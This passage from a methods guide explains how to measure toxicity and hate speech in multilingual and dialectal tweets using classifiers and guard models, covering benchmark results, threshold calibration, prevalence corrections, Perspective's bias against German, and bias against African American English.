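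Newer tests are more useful. In the ranking test by Sabadin and colleagues, the hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and some of the harmless ones quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives the AUC of TextDetox's classifier and two guard models in six of the eleven languages. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences), which is comparable to an AUC for yes-or-no decisions.

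| Language | TextDetox classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models did much better than the classifier in nine of the eleven languages, but barely better in Arabic and worse in romanised Hindi. Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, while the classifier missed 19%. PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both Arabic and Hindi, so a model's size or list of supported languages cannot replace a test in the language itself.

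The comparison puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because TextDetox built its data around vulgar language and these sentences contain none. The guard models were also used outside their main purpose, which is screening requests to chatbots. In English, PolyGuard missed under 1% of the implicit hate but flagged 61% of the harmless sentences that resembled it. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, though they didn't test its products.

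Larger general models can also miss a lot of toxic text. *SingGuard* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on RTP-LX, a set of toxicity-test prompts that people adapted into many languages. GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.45, so its flags were nearly always right, but it missed more than half of the toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 found only 29% of them.

*PGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.877 for Qwen3Guard 8B, and *SingGuard* reports 0.614 for GPT-5.1 on the same benchmark. The gap is less decisive than it looks, because the accuracy, precision and recall in *SingGuard* imply that about 75% of the prompts were toxic. A program that flagged every prompt in that mix would have an F1 of 0.86. If *PGuard* used the same mix, Qwen3Guard's F1 is only slightly better than that, and neither result predicts how the models would do on tweets, where most text is harmless.

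### Prompting against training

*When Does Hate Transfer?* tested whether a language model detects hate speech better with a prompt alone or with training in the target language. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 in 14 languages, and also fine-tuned the three small models on labelled examples. In every language, the worst fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one.

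When prompted, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 75 out of 100 in German, 55 in Persian and 45 in Urdu. Fine-tuned Llama 3 reached 90, 80 and 85 in the same languages. The Persian training set had only 2,060 texts, which a small team could label in a few weeks.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage because their training and test texts came from the same collections. They could learn each team's definition of hate, while the prompted models had to predict the annotators' decisions without that training. A researcher who labels tweets for a particular project and fine-tunes a model on them gets the same advantage. But the margin would probably be smaller on tweets from another source, and a newer or larger prompted model might narrow it.

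English training examples are a poor replacement for examples in the target language. Llama 3 scored 69 in German and 74 in Spanish after training on English, below the 74 and 79 it scored with a prompt alone. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that a different model also did worse in other languages after full training on English data than without any.

Training on related languages can help, however. Llama trained on Urdu scored 85 in Hindi, as high as Llama trained on Hindi, and combining Hindi, Urdu and Bengali examples raised the score to 90. Adding more languages isn't always better, since combining all 14 lowered the Persian score from 80 to 64.

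The 2025 ranking therefore holds only in part. Models trained on matching data still beat prompted ones, including GPT-4o. Without such data, however, a ready-made classifier is no longer a safer choice than a language model, at least for implicit hate in well-covered languages. It is still unknown how translating first compares with current guard models, because neither Sabadin and colleagues nor *When Does Hate Transfer?* included translation.

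### Choosing a route

The first row that fits the project gives the starting point.

| Situation | Route |
|---|---|
| The question is how much people swear | Score the original text, with a native speaker's word list as a check; don't translate |
| The tweets mix languages or use romanised spelling | Assume that no route works until a labelled sample shows otherwise |
| About 2,000 or more labelled tweets exist in the language, or the project can label them | Fine-tune a model and classify directly |
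| A classifier exists that trained on similar posts with a similar definition | Classify directly |
| Labelled tweets exist only in a closely related language | Fine-tune on those, then test in the target language |
| No suitable training data; the question is about hate speech | Give the original tweets to a guard model or judge, with a written definition |
| No suitable training data; the question is about general toxicity and translation is good | Translate into English, check for refusals and use an English classifier |
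| No suitable training data and poor translation | Label tweets before attempting a count |

Detoxify's multilingual model remains the easiest to try first for Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, but the Portuguese result is a reason to test translation as well. A researcher can run both methods on a few hundred labelled tweets and keep the one that ranks them better. The researcher then has to set the threshold for that method, because a tweet and its translation can get different scores.

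## Setting thresholds and comparing languages

There is no standard threshold, though many studies choose one between 0.5 and 0.7. Detoxify's developers say in a GitHub thread that 0.7 is a good starting point, but that the best value depends on the use and on how many false flags and misses the user can tolerate.

The choice of threshold can greatly change a small count. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) examines tweets directed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received about 3,700 tweets, of which ten had a Perspective toxicity score above 0.7 and two scored above 0.8.

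### Why a score of 0.7 does not mean 70%

If toxicity scores were calibrated, meaning that they worked as true probabilities, about 70 of every 100 tweets scoring 0.7 would be toxic.

Vidgen and colleagues checked Perspective's calibration on the election tweets. They picked 1,000 tweets spread evenly across the score range and had five people label each one. At a score of about 0.7, the chance that a majority called the tweet toxic was only about 20%. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, so good ranking does not guarantee calibration.

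Part of the explanation is that toxic text is rarer among tweets than in the collection used to set the scale. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. In such a collection, a calibrated score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. For tweets, the odds have to be adjusted:

odds = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

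Here s is the score and p is the true share of toxic tweets. For a score of 0.7, if one tweet in ten is toxic, the second fraction is 1/9 and the odds fall to 7 to 27, which is a 21% chance that the tweet is toxic. If one in a hundred is toxic, the chance is about 2%. The formula assumes that scores are distributed the same way for toxic tweets as for toxic comments in the balanced collection, and likewise for harmless ones. This is only roughly true, but the formula shows how a score of 0.7 can correspond to a low probability even if the model makes no new kinds of error on tweets.

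Calibration also depends on who does the labelling. One of the five annotators labelled 12 of the 1,000 election tweets toxic, and another labelled 103. Perspective's scores were too high by the standards of all five, but a researcher who recalibrated them to the first annotator's labels would report far less abuse than one who used the second's.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, found the same overestimate in comments on news stories. On Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, fewer than half of the comments scoring 0.5 were toxic. Comments with the same score were more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter, so a score's meaning can change with the platform as well as the language.

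### Why one threshold differs between languages

The same score can imply different chances of toxicity in two languages, even if the classifier is equally good in both. If 10% of Turkish tweets and 5% of Italian tweets are toxic, the formula gives a Turkish tweet scoring 0.7 a 21% chance of being toxic and an Italian tweet with the same score an 11% chance.

Classifiers usually perform better in some languages than in others. They tend to be less confident outside English, even when they are right. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured this with three commercial models that return a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. The models identified what a user wanted from requests in 51 languages. For "hey siri what's the time", one model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in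 Javanese. Among requests answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed a threshold of 0.9 an average of 9 to 12 percentage points more often.

In a smaller test of one model, Yao and colleagues looked for the threshold that would limit errors to at most 5% of accepted answers. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. The test had only 150 requests per language, so chance probably accounts for some of that range.

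Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 similar models in 14 languages on tasks that included recognising toxicity. For each model, they set a threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English. With the same threshold, 93.6% were right in German and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in Tamil was twice that in English. Toxicity recognition was among the most affected tasks. On human-translated toxicity prompts, accuracy was 20 points lower in Thai than in English and 37 points lower in Swahili.

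Setting a new threshold for each language removed most of the excess errors. With 200 labelled items per language, accuracy among accepted answers outside English returned to 94.7%. However, the models then accepted far fewer answers in Tamil (60%) than in English (85%), because their confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil, which no threshold can change. Similarly, in toxicity detection, a researcher can raise the threshold in one language until its flags are as precise as in another, but the classifier may then miss more of the abuse (lower recall).

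### How published studies have compared languages

Three studies handle the threshold differently. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (Shafin and Ahmed, 2025) examines accounts that Twitter had linked to governments. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) covers the eight weeks around Bluesky's public opening in 2024. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) analyses one day of political tweets.

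| Posts | Tool | Labels | Threshold | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million from state-linked accounts in 18 countries and regions | Perspective | Six, including profanity, insult and identity attack | 0.5 on any label | 1.5% of posts are toxic, with Russia highest at 5.3% |
| Bluesky posts in seven languages | Detoxify multilingual | Toxicity | None between languages; 0.5 between communities | Toxicity is low, and higher in English-speaking communities than in German and Japanese ones |
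| Tweets mentioning political allies or opponents in nine countries | Perspective, with Detoxify for Turkish | Toxicity | None; tweets ranked by score | Tweets to opponents are more toxic than tweets to allies in all nine |

Of the three studies, only the one on state-linked accounts reports the narrower labels. Of all its posts, 0.77% passed the 0.5 threshold for insult, 0.61% for profanity and 0.20% for identity attack. A third of the flagged posts did not pass it for general toxicity, so counting a post as toxic if any label exceeds 0.5 gives a much higher total than using the toxicity score alone. The labels' shares are also hard to compare, because 0.5 may be stricter for identity attack than for insult.

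Shafin and Ahmed attribute the differences between countries to strategy. They argue that Russia's rate of 5.3% fits its reputation for divisive campaigns, while Saudi Arabia's 0.35% fits a preference for promoting friendly messages. But the accounts wrote in different languages, and the only hand check covered 500 English posts. Perspective can't score Persian or Bangla. The researchers say they excluded posts in such languages, yet their percentages are shares of all 56.4 million posts, so unscored posts seem to count as harmless. Turkey's rate of 2.3% is especially hard to interpret because Perspective doesn't support Turkish.

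In the Bluesky study, Detoxify's scores differed significantly between several pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could come from either the users or the classifier. The median user in the German and Japanese communities had no messages flagged as toxic, compared with 3.7% for the median user in an English-speaking political community. This comparison is even weaker, because Detoxify supports neither German nor Japanese, and it did little better than guessing on the German texts that Desert Ant Labs tried. The low counts may simply mean that the classifier missed the abuse.

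### Perspective's bias against German

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Perspective scores languages alike and concluded that it gives German text much higher toxicity scores than other languages, whatever the topic.

The study used three sets of text. The first contained 2.67 million tweets posted between 2018 and 2021 in 11 European countries, collected by repeatedly choosing a random moment and downloading the 500 most recent tweets. The second contained tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 1.2 million in German and 1.5 million in Italian. The third contained summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German.

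| Text | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Random tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland | 0.075 |
| Random tweets from the eight other countries | 0.023 |
| German vaccine tweets | 0.132 |
| The same German tweets in English translation | 0.012 |
| Italian vaccine tweets | 0.026 |

More than 10% of the scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries were also repeats of a few exact values, identical to eight decimal places. In the other languages, the scores were spread smoothly. A model that returns scores to that many decimal places should rarely give two different tweets the same one, so the repetition suggests a fault in the model.

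Nogara and colleagues could not find what caused the spikes of repeated scores in German tweets. They ruled out the letters ä, ö and ü because German tweets without them had the same spikes and Swedish tweets, which also use ä and ö, did not. Common words such as "die", German for "the", appeared more often in tweets with the repeated scores, but the spikes remained in tweets without those words.

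To see how Perspective's bias against German would affect moderation, researchers compared 10,000 German vaccine tweets with their English translations. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many German tweets as English translations. Across all the thresholds they tried, the median increase was 430%, or about five times as many removals. Lee's summary for the University of Southern California, where one of the researchers works, is misleading about these figures. In *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, Lee attributes the 430% increase to Perspective's default threshold and says that German versions scored 8.5% higher. The median difference was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is several times the median English score.

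### Could the translation explain the gap?

The English versions would also score lower if the translation software had dropped or softened swearing. To check for this, Nogara and colleagues first translated Italian tweets into English with the same software, and the median score changed by no more than about 0.01. They then translated Italian tweets into both German and English. They report similar results, with the German versions scoring higher, but give no figures.

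The second check is more convincing because both versions had been translated, so swearing lost in translation would not by itself make the German versions look more toxic. The Wikipedia summaries also support this conclusion. Encyclopedia articles contain hardly any swearing, and nobody had translated the summaries for the test, yet the German ones scored significantly higher and had similar spikes. Summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese had no such spikes.

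These checks establish a bias in typical German text, but they are weaker evidence for the tenfold difference in removals. Most tweets contain no swearing, so the median can stay the same even if the translation software softens every swear word. Tweets scoring above 0.7 are the most likely to contain swearing, so softer translations could explain part of the difference there. Nogara and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between its German and English scores, and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. Much of that correlation follows from how the gap is calculated, since the gap nearly equals the German score if the English scores are mostly close to zero.

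The test covered only the general toxicity score, so it is unknown whether the insult and profanity labels have the same fault. Lee reports that the team plans to look at those next. Perspective produced the scores in September 2022 and late 2023, and because Jigsaw kept retraining the model, the size of the bias may differ at other dates.

### Earlier findings in doubt

*Toxic Bias*, by Nogara and colleagues, lists several earlier studies that this bias could affect. The most vulnerable is Hoseini and colleagues' analysis of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found German and Portuguese messages more toxic than English ones. The classifier's bias could explain the entire difference between German and English, but *Toxic Bias* did not test Portuguese.

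Czymara and colleagues compared YouTube comments after terror attacks, counting a comment as an ethnic insult if its identity attack score was above 0.9. The shares were 2.7% in the French data, 5.4% in the German and 6.3% in the British. If the identity attack label has the same bias, the true German figure is lower and the gap between Germany and France could shrink or disappear, though Britain would still have the highest share.

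A general upward shift in German toxicity scores would have less effect on studies that compare German posts only with each other. Lasser and colleagues reported very high average toxicity in German tweets from 2015 to 2018, and that level is now doubtful. Their findings about which replies tend to reduce hostility would be less affected, because they depend on differences among German tweets.

### How equal hatred can look unequal

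A much smaller bias than the German one can mislead a researcher counting something rare. Suppose two languages have 100,000 tweets each, and 0.7% of the tweets in each are hateful. The classifier finds half of the hateful tweets in each language, but its false-positive rate is 1% in the first and 4% in the second.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 700 | 700 |
| Hateful tweets flagged (recall 50%) | 350 | 350 |
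| Harmless tweets | 99,300 | 99,300 |
| Harmless tweets flagged (1% and 4%) | 993 | 3,972 |
| All flags | 1,343 | 4,322 |
| Precision | 26% | 8% |

Hate appears three times as common in language B as in language A, although its true share is the same in both. Collecting more tweets wouldn't help, because the number of false positives would grow in proportion.

If the researcher knows both error rates, some algebra removes the difference. Let p be the true prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of tweets flagged, q, has one part from hateful tweets and one from harmless tweets:

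q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

The true prevalence is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by recall minus the false-positive rate. For language A this is (0.01343 − 0.01) ÷ (0.50 − 0.01), and for language B it is (0.04322 − 0.04) ÷ (0.50 − 0.04). Both come to 0.7%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for imperfect medical tests.

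The correction is fragile when the category is rare, because the numerator is then the difference between two similar numbers. The table shows what happens in language A if the researcher's estimate of the error rates is slightly wrong.

| False-positive rate assumed | Recall assumed | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 50% | 1.10% |
| 1.0% (true) | 50% (true) | 0.70% |
| 1.2% | 50% | 0.29% |
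| 1.4% | 50% | −0.12% |
| 1.0% (true) | 40% | 0.88% |

An error of 0.2 points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about 0.4 points, more than half of the true value. A hand check of 1,000 harmless tweets can't reliably distinguish a false-positive rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%. A ten-point error in recall matters much less.

The same error is minor for a common category. If 10% of the tweets were toxic and the other rates were the same, assuming 1.2% instead of 1.0% would give an estimate of 9.6%. The correction is therefore more useful for general toxicity than for hate speech.

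### Estimating without a threshold

A threshold also discards information, since a tweet scoring 0.71 counts the same as one scoring 0.99. Vidgen and colleagues, and Wu and Resnick, recommend working with recalibrated scores instead. The researcher labels some tweets from every part of the score range, estimates the chance of toxicity at each score, and adds up those chances over the whole collection. The simplest version groups the scores into a few bands, as in this invented example for identity attack scores in one language.

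| Score | Tweets | Hateful share in the labelled sample | Estimated hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 94,000 | 0.2% | 188 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 4,500 | 5% | 225 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 713 |

The estimate is 0.7%, whereas counting tweets scoring above 0.7 would give 1.5%. The lowest band is the least reliable part of the estimate. If its 0.2% comes from one hateful tweet in a sample of 500, finding one more would add another 188 tweets to the total.

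Each language needs its own labelled sample, because using the English figures would bring back the original problem. Reusing a sample for later months is also risky. Wu and Resnick labelled comments from August 2021 and used them to estimate toxicity on three platforms throughout 2022. One method assumed that the chance of a comment being toxic at each score stayed the same. The other assumed that toxic and harmless comments each kept the same spread of scores, which the correction formula also requires. Late in the year, Twitter's estimated toxicity was higher than Reddit's under the first assumption and lower under the second.

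Their data support the first assumption for toxicity. When Perspective began returning much lower scores in May 2022, Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on the same labelled comments. The estimates based on the first assumption hardly changed, while those based on the second fell sharply, even though actual toxicity had probably not dropped so suddenly.

A wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is more accurate. In simulations with a true prevalence of 60%, relying on the first assumption when it was wrong gave an estimate of 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. If a classifier ranks tweets poorly in some language, recalibrating it is no substitute for finding a better one.

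### Choosing thresholds for a comparison

Some projects still need a set of flagged tweets, for instance to study who posts them. These projects should set the threshold for each language using labelled tweets in that language. For a rare category, it makes sense to match the false-positive rates first, because most flagged tweets are false positives. If a higher threshold in language B cuts the false-positive rate from 4% to 1% and recall from 50% to 35%, the classifier flags 1,238 tweets, close to the 1,343 in language A.

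Matching the error rates across languages removes a false difference in flag counts, but it can also make a real difference in hateful content look much smaller. If language B had twice as many hateful tweets as language A, the classifier would flag 1,476 tweets in B, only 10% more than in A. The flag counts therefore still need to be corrected for classifier errors.

Repeating the analysis at several thresholds is an easy way to check a ranking of languages. If one language has more flags at 0.5 and the other has more at 0.8, the data don't support a ranking. But a ranking that holds at every threshold may still be wrong, because a bias like the one against German can raise scores across the whole range.

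The safest comparisons stay within one language. Falkenberg and colleagues ranked tweets by toxicity and asked whether those mentioning political opponents ranked higher than those mentioning allies in the same country. Inflating every score in a language without reordering the tweets wouldn't change the result, so the finding can be compared across all nine countries. This design can't show which country is the most toxic. It would also mislead if the classifier wrongly flagged tweets mentioning opponents more often, for example because those tweets mention religious or ethnic groups more often.

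## Testing for errors on dialects and community speech

Even when all the tweets compared are in one language, a classifier can score one dialect as more toxic than another. Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a variety that many African Americans use, though not all the time. It has its own grammar, as in "She at the library studying", and some of its ordinary words sound rude to outsiders.

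*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of how Perspective scores African American English. "I saw his ass yesterday", which to speakers of the dialect means only "I saw him yesterday", scored 0.95 for toxicity, while the general American version scored 0.06. A greeting with the n-word, in the "-a" spelling that friends use, scored 0.90, while its general American version scored 0.07.

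### How a dialect comes to look toxic

The problem starts when researchers collect training data. Abuse is rare, so they often search for tweets containing words from a list of offensive terms. Some of those words are common in African American English, so the search brings in many harmless tweets in the dialect. Annotators see only the text, and those who don't know the dialect mark many of these tweets as offensive. A model trained on their labels learns to treat those words as signs of abuse, and perhaps also the harmless words and grammar that appear with them.

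Sap and colleagues found this link in two widely used sets of tweets. They used the same neighbourhood-based language model as in Blodgett and O'Connor's study of language filters to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, then correlated those estimates with the annotators' labels.

| Data set | Label | Correlation with African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 0.42 |
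| Davidson | Hate speech | −0.06 |
| Founta, 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 0.36 |
| Founta | Hateful | 0.14 |

The dialect correlates mainly with the labels for rudeness, which resemble Jigsaw's toxicity label more than its identity attack label. Most of its correlation with the "hateful" label comes from tweets that contain the n-word in its "-a" spelling. Without those tweets, the correlation falls to 0.05.

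These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong, because the tweets in African American English may have been ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of crowdworkers. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

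| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All the differences from the first group are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on the second question. But the instructions for the second and third groups, in addition to giving the dialect, said that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in African American English, so some workers may have followed that hint. The researchers acknowledge that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment still shows that the labels depend on what annotators know as well as on the text.

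Labels can also vary with annotators' beliefs. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on such labels could wrongly flag African American English and miss abuse aimed at Black people.

### What classifiers learn from the labels

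Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each set of tweets. The one trained on the Davidson data labelled 46% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. It also labelled 7.9% of offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with only 1.1% of those in African American English.

These error rates are based on the assumption that the annotators' labels are correct. If annotators were too harsh on African American English, some of the classifier's apparently correct flags were also wrong, and the real gap is larger.

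Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a broader test. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then applied each classifier to 1.1 million other tweets by users whose language was strongly associated with African Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language was associated with white Americans. The table gives the percentage of tweets that received each label.

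| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Founta | Hate | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in vocabulary. For example, the "-a" spelling of the n-word was fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained that word. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson data now labelled 58% of the black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

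Among tweets containing "bitch", however, the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets as hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Single words therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from other rude words that the comparison didn't control for, or from harmless features of the dialect.

Subject matter may also contribute. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in the Founta data were strongly associated with one racial group's language and unusually likely to be labeled abusive.

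### Detoxify's scores, label by label

The 2019 studies trained their own classifiers. Ghimire instead tested one that researchers use, Detoxify's original English model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The table gives the average scores, with the ratio and difference calculated from them.

| Label | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio | Difference |
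|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 | 0.131 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 | 0.109 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 | 0.074 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 | 0.041 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 | 0.022 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 | 0.002 |

The striking ratio for identity hate compares two small numbers. The difference between them is 0.041, less than a third of the difference for toxicity, and a small share of high-scoring tweets could produce it. Davidson and colleagues used tweets from the same collection, and 2.25% of their black-aligned tweets contained the n-word in its "-a" spelling. If the word was as common in Ghimire's sample and each tweet containing it scored 0.9 for identity hate, those tweets would account for about half of the difference.

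The average toxicity score is also a misleading guide to a typical tweet. The median for tweets in African American English was about 0.05, compared with an average of 0.279, so most of these tweets scored low and a minority scored very high.

The data have two larger weaknesses. First, a statistical model assigned the dialects based on vocabulary, so if it treated swear words as signs of African American English, it would have put more swearing in that sample. Second, nobody labelled the tweets for toxicity. Ghimire's false-positive rates assume that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so they actually measure the share of tweets flagged, whether toxic or not.

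Even so, Ghimire found that at every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the tweets in African American English, which would raise any count based on those flags. Not all of the extra flags are errors, since many of the obscenity flags may correctly mark swear words. The gap in identity hate flags is harder to explain by content. Davidson and colleagues expected racist language to be more common in white-aligned tweets, since African Americans are often its targets.

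Detoxify's newer "unbiased" and multilingual models may behave differently, and Ghimire recommends running the same test on them.

### Drag queens and mock impoliteness

Communities can also share a style of speech without sharing a dialect. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) examined "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. They ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

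That comparison combines two kinds of error. Playful insults raise the drag queens' scores, and polite wording can keep a white nationalist's score low. Making the classifier less sensitive would lower the drag queens' scores, but it would also give low scores to more politely worded white nationalist posts.

USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports Dorn's finding that the less well represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. Dorn's team suggests that algorithms mistake language common in queer communities for abuse. The scores alone don't prove that, because the groups may also differ in how often they swear or reply to harassment.

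### An audit of five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives percentages for two of the four data sets. HateXplain contains short texts with explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains real posts that rely more on stereotypes.

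| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | Social Bias: harmless flagged | Social Bias: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2 | 20.0 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 76.8 | 4.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 61.2 | 10.3 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 41.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 42.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

All five services flagged more harmless texts in HateXplain and missed more hate in the Social Bias collection. Of the three services with the fewest false flags on HateXplain, OpenAI's missed the least hate, but it missed more than half of the hate in the Social Bias collection. A researcher who tested it only on explicit hate would badly overestimate its recall.

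The errors also varied with the group a text was about. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although only half were toxic. In one collection, Perspective separated toxic from non-toxic texts better for Latino people than for any other group (an AUC of 0.98), but in ToxiGen it did so worse for them than for any other group (0.72). Results from one data set are therefore not enough to determine which group a classifier serves worst.

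Some of the errors came from the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the toxic texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, but its AUC was 0.83. A lower threshold would have caught more of the toxic texts.

The audit concluded that the services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts opposing hate, much as HateCheck had found for Perspective. But the audit grouped texts by the people they mention, not by who wrote them, so a service could do well on texts about Black people and still misclassify tweets in African American English.

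### Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Spanish

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested toxicity detection in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, including nine varieties of Arabic. They used machine translation and dialect-conversion software to produce versions of ToxiGen sentences, then had three small language models rate how toxic each version was. For Bengali, a speaker from Dhaka also rephrased the sentences aloud, and a speech-recognition program transcribed the speech.

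The study measured how much each model's accuracy differed between a standard variety and the related dialects. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Language | NeMo | Phi-3 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | 6.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| English | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Finnish | 12.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The small differences are less reassuring than they look, because the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time. A model can also be similarly accurate on standard and dialect sentences while making very different errors on each. If half the sentences in each group were toxic, a model that called every standard sentence harmless and every dialect sentence toxic would be 50% accurate on both, even though it flagged every harmless dialect sentence.

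The models didn't always score highest on the standard variety. Phi-3 and Aya-23 did best on North Mesopotamian Arabic, and Phi-3 did better on the Dhaka speaker's Bengali than on standard Bengali. But these were small models from 2024, and translated sentences contain little of the local slang and swearing that cause errors on tweets.

The newer guard models still have trouble with Arabic, even in tests that don't separate its dialects. Sabadin and colleagues found that PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate. It missed at most 6% in each of the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi.

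Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, report that their model, which rewrites toxic sentences politely, missed regional swear words in Spanish and Chinese. In one Spanish sentence, it removed two vulgar words but kept "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for something worthless. Dang and D'Elia checked 150 outputs per language and found only one such case in Spanish and one in Mandarin. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, especially for classifiers, but they are a good reason to ask speakers from each region for words to test.

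A classifier can also flag harmless text because a word is vulgar in another dialect. "Coger" is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain and a vulgar word for sex in Mexico and Argentina, so a model trained on Mexican labels could flag a Spaniard's post about taking the bus.

### A test to run before comparing groups

The quickest check uses pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two dialects. The first two pairs below come from Ghimire and the third from Sap and colleagues.

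| Standard | Dialect | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| She is at the library studying. | She at the library studying. | No "is" |
| I am not bothering anyone. | I ain't bothering nobody. | Double negative |
| I saw him yesterday. | I saw his ass yesterday. | Rude-sounding word |

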